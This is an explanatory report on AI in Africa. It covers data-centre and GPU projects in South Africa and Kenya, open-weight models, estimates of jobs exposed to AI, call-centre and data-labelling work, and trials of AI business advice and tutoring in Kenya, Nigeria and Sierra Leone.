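Buying a chip is harder still. Brookings puts the cost of an A100 at 22 per cent of annual output per person in South Africa, 69 per cent in Senegal and 75 per cent in Kenya. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because they imply a price below $2,000 and an A100 usually sells for several times that.

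More computing power is becoming available, mostly in South Africa. In August 2026 three companies announced a cloud service there with more than 400 Nvidia GPUs (Moyo, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*, 2026). The University of Cape Town plans to use money from a £58 million British and Canadian programme to build the largest GPU cluster for AI research at any African university (University of Cape Town, *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative*, 2026). In May the project's partners were still working out the design (Thwani, *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure*, 2026). Chip counts don't show who gets to use the chips, so nobody can tell from these projects how far Zindi's 95 per cent has fallen.

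### Cassava's AI factory in Cape Town

Masiyiwa's company, Cassava Technologies, has the best-known plan for giving Africans their own compute, using GPU data centres it calls "AI factories". In March 2025 it said it would deploy Nvidia's technology in South Africa by June and then in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to Semafor's *Cassava Technologies to deploy Nvidia software in South Africa* (2025). That November Masiyiwa promised 12,000 GPUs. The first 3,000 were going into a site outside Cape Town, and the company said customers had already booked 90 per cent of that phase, as Daily Maverick's *Stanlib adds pension funds to Cassava’s bet on African AI factories* (2025) reported.

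A year later the Cape Town factory had 2,000 GPUs, a sixth of the number Masiyiwa had promised, according to *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (Tredger, 2026). Low demand doesn't seem to be the reason, since the site is already full, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). Cassava is now aiming for 40,000 GPUs, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026), and is talking to American and Middle Eastern investors about raising up to $1 billion. Its earlier budget was about $700 million for 12,000 GPUs, or roughly $60,000 each, and at that price $1 billion would buy about 17,000.

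Cassava Technologies presents its AI factory as a matter of sovereignty. In *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*, the company promises to keep data within African borders and to adapt models to local languages, starting with Swahili. Zindi is a partner, and its chief executive praises the project in the same statement.

Cassava's ownership is much more mixed than the word "sovereign" suggests. The company has a Zimbabwean founder, headquarters in Britain and American investors. Google led a $90 million investment in it in 2024, and Nvidia bought a stake in late 2025, after Cassava had announced its plan to buy Nvidia's chips. According to Daily Maverick, Google will also use some of the factory's GPUs to offer its Gemini models across Africa.

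South Africans do own some of the data centres. Stanlib, a Johannesburg asset manager, agreed to use money from local pension funds to take joint control of the South African arm of Cassava's data-centre subsidiary. This gives South Africans some control over the data centres and a share of the rent, but it also means their pensions will lose money if demand for AI computing collapses.

The electricity comes through the national grid, with diesel generators as backup. South African data centres increasingly buy power from distant solar farms by "wheeling", in which the farm feeds electricity into the grid in one province and the customer draws the same amount in another. Cassava's subsidiary has started building a 12-megawatt solar farm near Bloemfontein, but it is meant to supply a different Cape Town site and future ones in Johannesburg. Solar panels average only a quarter to a third of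 their maximum output over a day and night, so the farm would cover only part of the 6-megawatt expansion planned at that other Cape Town site.

Cassava's Boyd Chislett told a Cape Town conference that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts, as Tredger reported. At that ratio, the present factory needs only about 5 megawatts. Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026) warns that the whole industry's plans could take South African data centres past 1,200 megawatts, roughly what one stage of the country's rolling blackouts saves.

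In *The grid inside the grid*, Awonusi (2026) argues that a private solar farm adds electricity but still depends on power lines that the public pays for. If data centres reserve scarce space on those lines, other new power stations may have to wait to connect. Awonusi doesn't want governments to turn data centres away, but asks whether the host country ends up with more power and computing than before. It is too early to answer that for Cape Town.

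### The data centre Kenya didn't get

Kenya's experience shows that a country can want the foreign investment that would make it dependent and still have trouble getting it. In May 2024 President William Ruto announced that Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, would build a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, northwest of Nairobi. It would run on geothermal power, on land owned by KenGen, Kenya's main electricity producer. Two years later the developers had not started construction, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

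Ruto blamed a lack of electricity. He said the centre would need a third of Kenya's capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and also that switching it on would mean cutting off half the country. But at Cassava's prices and power needs, $1 billion would equip a centre of about 40 megawatts, so Ruto was probably describing what the site might need after many expansions. He was also using the story to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme.

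The other explanation is that the government wouldn't guarantee that public bodies would buy as much computing each year as Microsoft wanted, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. Kenya's Treasury had also declined to approve the funding. If the guarantee was the obstacle, the Treasury may have protected Kenya from a bad kind of dependence, in which taxpayers owe a foreign company for computing whether or not public bodies need it.

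Nobody has formally cancelled the project. In September 2026, Whitehead still called it Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa (*Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*). Some experts concluded that countries should build smaller, local data centres instead (allAfrica, *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres*, 2026). A smaller centre is easier to power and to fill, though it will probably charge more for each hour of computing.

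### Openly released models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the models. An African company can adapt such a model to its own language, keep customers' data on its own machines and avoid paying a foreign supplier for every question. Brookings reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, rivalled the best closed models of early 2025 at about 3 per cent of the running cost.

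The Brookings analysis nevertheless expresses doubt that open models will free African developers from dependence. The companies decide what to release and can change their minds, as OpenAI and later the French company Mistral did. Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher, said he meets scepticism when he asks companies for access to their models.

This objection is weaker for models that people can download. Brookings uses "open-access" broadly, to include models that stay on the developer's computers and that users reach over the internet. A company can withdraw those models at any time, but it can't take back weights that a university in Kigali has already saved. The university then depends on the company only for new versions. That dependence still matters because the field moves quickly, but an old model that works is a useful fallback.

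Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Most of Zindi's data scientists had no GPU. Small models will run on a laptop, but the most capable open ones need a data centre. Electricity is also unreliable, even for people who have it. Brookings puts the average in sub-Saharan Africa at 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. In October 2026 Cassava began hosting Nvidia's open Nemotron models for its customers, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. Those customers don't depend on an American cloud company, but they still depend on Nvidia, which is also American, for both the model and the chips.

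Open models also make misuse harder to prevent. Brookings emphasises their safety benefits, because outside researchers can look for faults and give a model extra safety training. But people can use the same kind of training to remove a model's refusals, and the developer can't see what they ask it or shut it off. Extra safety training doesn't offset this, because it protects only the people who use that copy, and an attacker can pick a different one. Brookings itself says African states are poorly equipped to enforce safeguards against AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons.

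African governments that worry about both dependence and catastrophe face a conflict over open models. An open model that translates well or helps with farming carries little risk of catastrophe, and governments have good reason to support it. The case for supporting a model that could help a novice make a pathogen is much weaker, even if releasing it would free some African companies from a foreign supplier.

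### When the government has control

South Africa has a national policy on data and cloud computing, but Nyamnjoh and Timcke warn in their essay for Africa Is a Country that governments can declare authority while relying on foreign clouds, imported models, consultants and purchasing deals that outsiders cannot inspect. A law that requires "sovereign" computing may give the business to whichever company best markets itself as "sovereign".

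Real national control over technology can be worse for citizens than dependence on foreign companies. Nigeria's own government cut its citizens off from a foreign service when it blocked Twitter from June 2021 to January 2022. Uganda's police used imported cameras to make arrests during a crackdown, and a government that also owned the cloud would need permission from even fewer people to search citizens' data. A foreign company may refuse a government's request for data, although it may just as easily agree in order to keep the contract.

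This objection is a reason to limit ministers' power, but it doesn't make foreign control safe. Some of the best remedies restrain both governments and companies. Awonusi wants governments to publish the electricity, water, land, tax and guarantee terms of every large data-centre deal, and to require investment in the shared grid and access for local users. In May 2026 community organisations in Cape Town challenged the American company Equinix's plans for two data centres, which could together need up to 160 megawatts. They argued that the applications gave too little information about power, water, emissions and backup generators. The city would also need that information to bargain with the company.

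## Does AI cost Africa jobs or create them?

A data centre needs few staff once it is running, so AI will affect African employment mainly through people who use it at work or compete with it. The evidence so far is mixed. South Africa's outsourced services added more jobs in 2025 than in any year since 2018, but in April 2026 a data-work company in Nairobi announced more than 1,100 redundancies. Most published figures on AI and African jobs estimate how exposed occupations are to AI, not how many jobs have been lost or gained.

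### How researchers calculate exposure

The UN's International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish research institute built the most widely applicable index. They started with nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. They used a survey of 1,640 workers, expert reviews and AI models to score how far generative AI, which produces text and images, could automate each task. They then calculated each occupation's average score and how much the scores of its tasks varied.

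Suppose a payroll clerk's four tasks score 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 for exposure to AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is 0.7, and the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the average, is 0.07. AI could do most of this job, so the clerk is at risk. An office manager's tasks might score 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35. AI could write the manager's reports but not settle a quarrel between staff, so the manager will probably keep the job and get more done. In American data, demand for workers has fallen where average exposure is high and risen where the scores vary widely, which supports using both measures to distinguish jobs at risk from jobs that AI makes more productive.

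A country's exposure is the share of its workers who are in exposed occupations. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) calculated this for 135 countries in *Disruption without Dividend*. They found that about 32 per cent of jobs in high-income countries are exposed, compared with about 15 per cent in low-income ones. In Ethiopia and Zimbabwe the share is 10 per cent or less.

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) estimates for sub-Saharan Africa. It uses an index that compares what AI can do with the human abilities each occupation needs, then separates jobs that would still need a person in charge from jobs that might not. The World Bank's figures, from its announcement *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), cover all low- and middle-income countries together.

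| Estimate | Jobs AI could replace | Jobs AI could help with | Jobs AI would affect little |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, low- and middle-income countries | 4.5% | 16.2% | 79.3% |
| World Bank, high-income countries | 14.2% | 18.7% | 67.1% |
| IMF, sub-Saharan Africa | 12.9% | 9.8% | 77.3% |
| IMF, Europe | about 31% | about 25% | about 44% |

The World Bank and the IMF both expect AI to have little effect on nearly four in five jobs in the poorer countries they studied, but they disagree about the rest. By the World Bank's figures, AI could help with more than three times as many jobs as it could replace, whereas by the IMF's, more jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are at risk than stand to gain.

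Sub-Saharan Africa is poorer than the World Bank's group of countries as a whole, so it should have fewer office jobs at risk. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the methods rather than the choice of countries. The IMF team counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores above the median, so about half of all occupations qualify by definition. This makes its figures more useful for comparing regions than for predicting how many people will lose their jobs.

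### A hundred workers in each economy

The example below compares 100 workers in a low-income African country with 100 in a rich one. The exposure figures are rounded from the ILO and World Bank estimates, and the farming shares are assumptions. In the African country, the example assumes that 72 per cent of people in jobs at risk are online, the share Gmyrek and colleagues found among graduates in such jobs in low-income countries. For people in jobs that AI could help with, it assumes 36 per cent, the share of people online in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region.

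| | Low-income African country | Rich country |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 50 | 3 |
| Other workers AI would affect little | 35 | 65 |
| Workers AI could help | 12 | 18 |
| Of those, workers who are online | 4 | 18 |
| Workers AI could replace | 3 | 14 |
| Of those, workers who are online | 2 | 14 |

Farming explains most of the difference in total exposure. Of the African country's 50 non-farm workers, 15 are exposed, or 30 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in the rich country. But the kind of exposure still differs, because only 6 per cent of those workers are in jobs AI could replace, compared with 14 per cent in the rich country. The example would not fit South Africa, where farming employs fewer than 5 per cent of workers.

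Informal work also lowers both the threat and the benefit of AI. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. A woman who runs her own market stall has no employer to replace her with software. A chatbot might help her compare suppliers, but she also has no employer to pay for it or train her to use it.

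Poor internet access reduces AI's potential benefits much more than its threat to jobs. In the example, it cuts the number of people AI could help from twelve to four, but the number at risk only from three to two. Office workers tend to be online already, whereas many of the people AI could help are shop assistants and drivers. In Guinea-Bissau only 4.3 per cent of shop assistants have internet access, while in Poland nearly all do. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poorer countries may feel the disruption before they see the gains.

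Their most striking example, Mali, is less reliable. They write that 12 per cent of jobs in Mali are exposed to AI and that only a tenth of the people in those jobs are online, which leaves 1.2 per cent of workers able to use AI in their jobs. But they also report that in the richest fifth of Malian households, 22 per cent of workers have both internet access and a job AI could help with. If that fifth contains about a fifth of all workers, those people alone make up more than 4 per cent of the workforce. The surveys in Mali and its neighbours ask about internet access at home, and a clerk without it may still be online at the office.

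### What exposure figures leave out

People with the same job title do different work in different countries. Gmyrek and colleagues compared surveys of what workers do in 46 countries and found that those in poorer countries did less analysis and more manual or routine work, even in occupations highly exposed to AI. When they adjusted for this, Ghana's exposure relative to other countries fell substantially. But the surveys from poorer countries date from 2012 to 2016, and office work in Accra has probably become more digital since then.

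Measures of exposure also leave out cost. Software that costs $50 a month is much more attractive to an employer if it replaces a clerk who earns $4,000 a month than if it replaces one who earns $150. Low wages therefore protect some jobs for a time, though AI prices are falling fast. Many employers and workers also do not yet use AI. In most sub-Saharan African countries, fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people use it, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* data page.

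Exposure scores do have some predictive value. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* found that people in more exposed occupations use AI more. But the analysis left out low-income countries because it had too few observations from them, so it did not test the scores in countries like Mali or Ethiopia.

The scores also describe tasks as they are now, so they can't include occupations that AI has yet to create, or the extra customers a firm may win when its prices fall. They may miss losses too, because AI has improved since the ILO published its index in 2025. If cheap robots learn to weed and harvest, farming will no longer protect half the workers in the example.

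Job advertisements come closer to measuring what has happened. A study of 84 economies from 2021 to 2025, which the World Bank cites, found that ChatGPT's release reduced advertisements in high-income countries for jobs AI could replace. The effect in poorer countries was much smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is mildly reassuring, but most people in informal jobs, such as builders in Lusaka, seldom find work through online advertisements.

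The World Bank also found that the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries between 2012 and 2023. This is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

### The jobs educated young people want

The IMF team considers "irrelevance" a greater danger for sub-Saharan Africa than disruption. That is a fair conclusion from the region's average exposure to AI. But the average includes millions of farmers whom today's AI will barely affect, so it doesn't describe the risk to a graduate in Dakar, who is looking for a very different kind of job.

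Graduates in poor countries are almost as exposed to AI as graduates in rich ones. Gmyrek and colleagues estimate that 32.5 per cent of graduates in low-income countries have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7 per cent in high-income countries. In Senegal, 30 per cent of workers in the richest fifth of households have exposed jobs, compared with 6 per cent in the poorest fifth. Many of these are jobs that families pay school fees to help their children get.

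Suppose only eight of the 100 workers in the low-income country have a formal office job. If AI replaced three of them, total employment would fall by 3 per cent, but the country would lose more than a third of its office jobs. Some of those people would find other work, probably with lower pay and no contract, so measured unemployment might hardly rise.

The larger loss may be jobs that are never created. In today's rich countries, office work gave many women their first paid job and gave young people a place to learn. Gmyrek and colleagues fear a "white-collar bypass", in which African and other poorer countries never develop these occupations because software does the work first. The risk matters for Kenya, where information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank.

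This would happen while the number of young workers is rising sharply. Schindler and colleagues estimate that sub-Saharan Africa will need up to 15 million new jobs a year by 2030. No equally solid regional count exists of the new formal jobs being created. A United Nations report, as summarised by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, says only that employment in Africa is growing more slowly than the population and that most people still make a living from informal work.

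South Africa's economy added 101,000 jobs between July and September 2026, according to official figures, but the number of unemployed people rose by 97,000 to 8.6 million, or 33.7 per cent of the labour force. The labour force grew by nearly 200,000 in those three months, about two people for every extra job. The jobs figure includes informal work, so the growth in formal jobs may have been smaller. AI may not have caused any of this, since South Africa had mass unemployment long before ChatGPT.

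### Call centres and back offices

Outsourcing is one of the few industries that hire many young Africans for office work. Samuel Segun and Tony Elumelu fear that AI will close this route to development. Most outsourcing jobs score high on indices of exposure to AI.

South Africa's experience so far does not support their fear. The industry added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in 2025, and young people took about nine in ten of them, according to Mzekandaba's *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave* (2026). The Western Cape, the province around Cape Town, accounted for 13,056 of the jobs, up from 9,549 a year earlier, according to Mzekandaba's *Business services job opportunities on the rise* (2026). Foreign companies were still expanding in 2026. Atain, for example, opened a centre in Cape Town in August and planned to increase its local workforce from about 1,500 to 2,100.

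The national figures come from Business Process Enabling South Africa (BPESA), an industry body that promotes the country to foreign clients. They cover jobs created, so they may be higher than the net increase if other centres cut staff. Even so, the growth is too large for AI to have already eliminated most call-centre jobs.

BPESA has become less optimistic about job growth. The most ambitious scenario in a 2021 national plan was 500,000 jobs by 2030, and the industry has created about 200,000 since 2006. BPESA's chief executive, Reshni Singh, now expects about 150,000 more by 2030, according to Mzekandaba's *BPO sector unlikely to reach 500 000 jobs target* (2026). Singh gave AI as one reason. Another was that clients increasingly want complex work, such as finance and information technology, which employs fewer people than answering calls.

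The lower forecast is still ambitious. Singh included 2026 in the period, so 150,000 jobs would mean 30,000 a year for five years, more than the industry created in its best year since 2018. If AI slows hiring at all, South Africa could miss this target as well.

AI is also changing the work of call-centre staff in South Africa. Industry leaders told Whitehead (2026), in *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*, that AI now handles many of the routine calls and leaves staff with harder problems that take longer to solve. Beginners used to learn by resetting passwords and checking balances. If software does those tasks, employers may prefer experienced applicants, and school-leavers would find it harder to get hired.

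In one study, customer-support workers with an AI assistant got through 15 per cent more work, according to the World Bank. At that rate, 87 people can do the work of 100, so a call centre with 100 staff and no new business needs 13 fewer. If lower costs bring in 15 per cent more business, it needs the same number as before. South Africa's call centres have gained clients fast enough to keep hiring, but software that handles a whole call without a person could reduce staff numbers much faster than an assistant does.

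Evidence from South Asia is less encouraging. AI has cut monthly advertisements there for the most replaceable white-collar jobs by about 20 per cent, and hiring slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at local ones. Egypt and Morocco, which have set themselves up as regional centres for exporting services, could face the same pressure, because companies that can move work abroad can also automate it.

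Freelancers seem to have suffered more. Betai and Chen (2025), cited by Gmyrek and colleagues, studied one large online marketplace where clients in rich countries mostly hire people in poorer ones. They estimate that after ChatGPT's release, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the value of contracts by 48 per cent. South African call centres may be feeling the same pressure more slowly, because a client can drop a freelance translator overnight, while a British bank with a Cape Town call centre has contracts, trained staff and complaints to deal with.

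South Africa's results can't be generalised to Kenya, Ghana or Egypt. About 60 per cent of its outsourcing workforce serves British clients, and it has an established industry, workers who speak good English and a convenient time zone. A country only starting to build call centres would be competing with both South Africa and AI software. Militzer (2026), in *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*, writes that AI is challenging earlier ideas about how to create outsourcing jobs for young Africans.

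### Data work in Nairobi

AI also creates jobs in data work, and Nairobi became a centre for both labelling and content moderation. Sama, a San Francisco company, did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from Nairobi, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). One moderator Hellerstein interviewed had taught science to university students.

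Data labelling pays little by the clients' standards. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers in Kenya took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI. A 2,000-hour year at those rates comes to $2,640 to $4,000, more than Kenya's annual output per person. So the job could cost OpenAI very little and still be a good one by local standards, which helps explain why educated people took it.

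The psychological harm is harder to justify. Moderators spend their days looking at killings, suicides and the sexual abuse of children. In December 2024, lawyers for former Facebook moderators filed medical reports in a Nairobi court showing that more than 140 of them had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. They were suing the companies, so their diagnoses can't be used to estimate how common the disorder is among all moderators. But so many diagnoses at one site are strong evidence that the work was dangerous.

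Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal disagreed and let the former moderators' cases proceed. The dispute was still going on in November 2026 (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). The central question is whether Meta or its contractor is responsible for the harm to the moderators' health.

Other claims have followed. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, for trauma and exploitation. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating staff and dismissing those who did not comply. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for conditions they call exploitative.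 The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

In a separate case against Meta in Kenya, Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute allege that Meta's algorithms spread hatred on Facebook during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. The case was due back in the High Court on 12 November 2026. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. If so, the hope of jobs is already making it harder for Africans to hold a foreign technology company to account.

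In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT also voted in Nairobi to form a union. But a union of contractors' staff is in a weak bargaining position when the client can move the work elsewhere.

Sama announced in 2026 that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The company said it had tried and failed to keep the work.

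AI may have taken over the jobs of the people who trained it, since models can now label many images and texts themselves, and developers increasingly want doctors or programmers to check difficult answers. But a client may also leave because of price, lawsuits or bad publicity. The loss of one contract isn't enough to tell which cause was responsible, and total demand for data work in Kenya could be falling or moving to other companies. In either case, the workers had little protection, because more than a thousand jobs depended on one customer.

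### Young workers in the United States and France

The best evidence on AI and young workers comes from richer countries, and it is also mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A year earlier they had put the relative fall at about 13 per cent. But they found no widespread displacement of workers. In October 2026 the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it could detect no fall in total headcount.

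In both countries, AI seems to do harm mostly by keeping young people from being hired. The IMF's *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (2026) also links the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed occupations where AI does little to help the worker, and describes this as a problem for young people. African governments that watch only for mass redundancies could miss this effect, because a firm in Nairobi that stops recruiting ten trainees a year doesn't announce it, and the people it would have hired don't know they missed out on a job.

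South Africa's call centres have so far added jobs, and young people have taken nearly all of them. One possible reason is that companies in London are cutting costs by using both AI and cheaper staff abroad, so some entry-level work moves from Britain to Cape Town. If so, South Africa would benefit only until software became cheaper than its workers for the same calls.

### The records that would settle it

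The Stanford researchers could measure the effect on young Americans because they had monthly payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of workers. African governments could do something similar with the income tax and social security returns that formal employers file. The returns would need to include each worker's age and occupation, which tax forms often leave out. Researchers could then compare hiring of people under 25 in exposed and less exposed occupations at the same firm, before and after it adopted AI. AI would be the most likely cause if hiring fell only in the exposed occupations, while a weak economy would better explain a fall in all of them.

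Outsourcing companies could answer a narrower question much sooner. They know how many calls software handles, how many hours they bill to each client and how many beginners they hire. Sama and its competitors could publish the number of paid hours spent on moderation, basic labelling and expert checking, which would show whether data work is shrinking or changing. Companies won't readily share these figures with rivals, but a statistics office could collect them in confidence and publish the totals. Kenya and South Africa could reasonably ask for the figures in return for the support they give the industry.

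Payroll records would still leave out market traders, drivers and everyone else without a formal employer. To cover these workers, governments need to run household surveys every year or two that ask about occupation and AI use. The detailed African surveys that Gmyrek and colleagues used cover ten countries, including Ethiopia, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, and all date from 2021 or 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

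## Does AI narrow or widen the income gap with richer countries?

On the evidence so far, AI seems more likely to widen the income gap between African countries and richer ones than to narrow it, though it is too early to see an effect in national income figures. AI could change the gap even if it leaves the number of jobs in African countries unchanged. AI tutoring has raised test scores in several African trials, but results from clinics and small firms are weaker, and people in rich countries use AI much more.

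The answer depends partly on how one measures the gap. Suppose output per person is $2,000 a year in an African country and $50,000 in a rich one, a ratio of 25 to 1. If AI raises output by 10 per cent in the African country and 5 per cent in the rich one, the ratio falls to just under 24 to 1, but the difference in dollars grows from $48,000 to $50,300. The ratio is more useful here, because the dollar gap can grow even when the poorer country is catching up. Even if the ratio rises, people in the African country may be better off than before.

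### How AI could move the gap either way

AI could narrow the gap because expert advice is worth most where experts are scarce. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They add that in poorer countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions by existing staff could save many of these patients. Small firms also lack advice. A training course for business owners usually costs hundreds of dollars per person, while an AI adviser costs a few dollars.

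AI could widen the gap by closing older routes out of poverty, namely factory and call-centre work, as Tony Elumelu fears. Poorer countries attracted that work with low wages, but if software or robots can do it at the same price anywhere, companies have less reason to move it to Nairobi or Addis Ababa. South Africa's call centres were still adding jobs in 2025, so that route had not yet closed there.

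The profits from AI will also go mostly to the countries that own the models and chips. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to allAfrica's *AI Explained* (2026), which summarises a report by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Most rich countries, like African ones, own little of this computing power, so Kenya could fall further behind the United States while catching up with Italy.

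How much money leaves African countries depends on the price of AI. At Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, an AI assistant cost 4 cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that patients whose clinicians used it spent 15 cents less on antibiotics. If competition keeps prices that low, most of the benefit will stay with the people who use AI.

### Advice for small firms in Kenya

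In a Kenyan experiment, AI advice seems to have hurt the weakest firms, though it should help them most if a lack of expertise is what holds firms back. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023. Half of the owners, chosen at random, got a WhatsApp adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and was instructed to tailor its answers to Kenyan firms. The others got a standard business guide. The researchers asked about sales and profits four times over two months, and 97 per cent of the owners answered every time.

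On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to look separately at firms that were performing above and below the median before the trial. Sales and profits fell by nearly 10 per cent among the weaker firms and rose by about 15 per cent among the stronger ones. The evidence of benefit is less firm than the evidence of harm, because the margin of error for the stronger firms included no gain at all.

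*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports that the weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. In their 2024 draft of the paper, Otis and colleagues had thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. According to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which often cost more than they brought in. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café rented out gaming accessories.

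This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the results, and it was their second attempt at one. The typical owner in the trial was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so the results may not apply to an older market trader who left school early. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might ask about a firm's costs before suggesting a price cut. A better model should give bad advice less often, but the owner would still have to decide which advice to follow.

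AI may do more for people who have yet to start a business. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, cites a 2025 study by Cao and Bhatia in which AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially people without management experience. But if founders without that experience struggle to tell good advice from bad, many of the new firms may not last.

### Tutoring in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

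The results from schools are better. In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, in twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks in June and July 2024. Teachers gave them a starting prompt and kept them on task.

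The researchers chose the participants by lottery from students who had volunteered. Those who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher in the school's own end-of-year English exam, although it covered much more than the programme had.

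But the programme offered 18 hours of supervised English while the other students got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the additional time and the teachers' attention. Only 64 per cent of the students offered a place took the final test, and 50 per cent of the others did. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues adjusted for this. Without the largest school, however, the gain on the whole test, which also covered AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 standard deviations to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the code for the World Bank and reproduced every result, which rules out calculation errors but not weaknesses in the design.

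De Simone and colleagues put the gain over six weeks at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Any moderate gain looks huge by that measure, mostly because students in poorer countries learn so little in a normal year. Their literacy improves by only about 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in a school year, according to *five recent ai tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The same post describes an earlier trial of Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, with 637 students in Ghana. Scores on a 35-question test rose by about 5 points for students who used Rori and 2 for those who didn't, but a quarter of the students dropped out.

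A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of extra lessons. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and Fab AI, covers 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Port Loko District. From October to December 2025, half the classes used Gemini in some of their normal maths lessons, and the others carried on as usual. Teachers in both groups had the same training. Students who had Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.5.

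Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. Far fewer students missed the final test than in Nigeria. According to the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 took it.

In both countries, the students who were already ahead gained the most. The Sierra Leone results imply that a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, students from better-off homes also gained more, perhaps because some of the poorer ones had hardly used a computer before. AI tutoring could therefore raise a country's average while leaving its poorest students further behind their classmates.

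### Clinics in Nairobi and Kano

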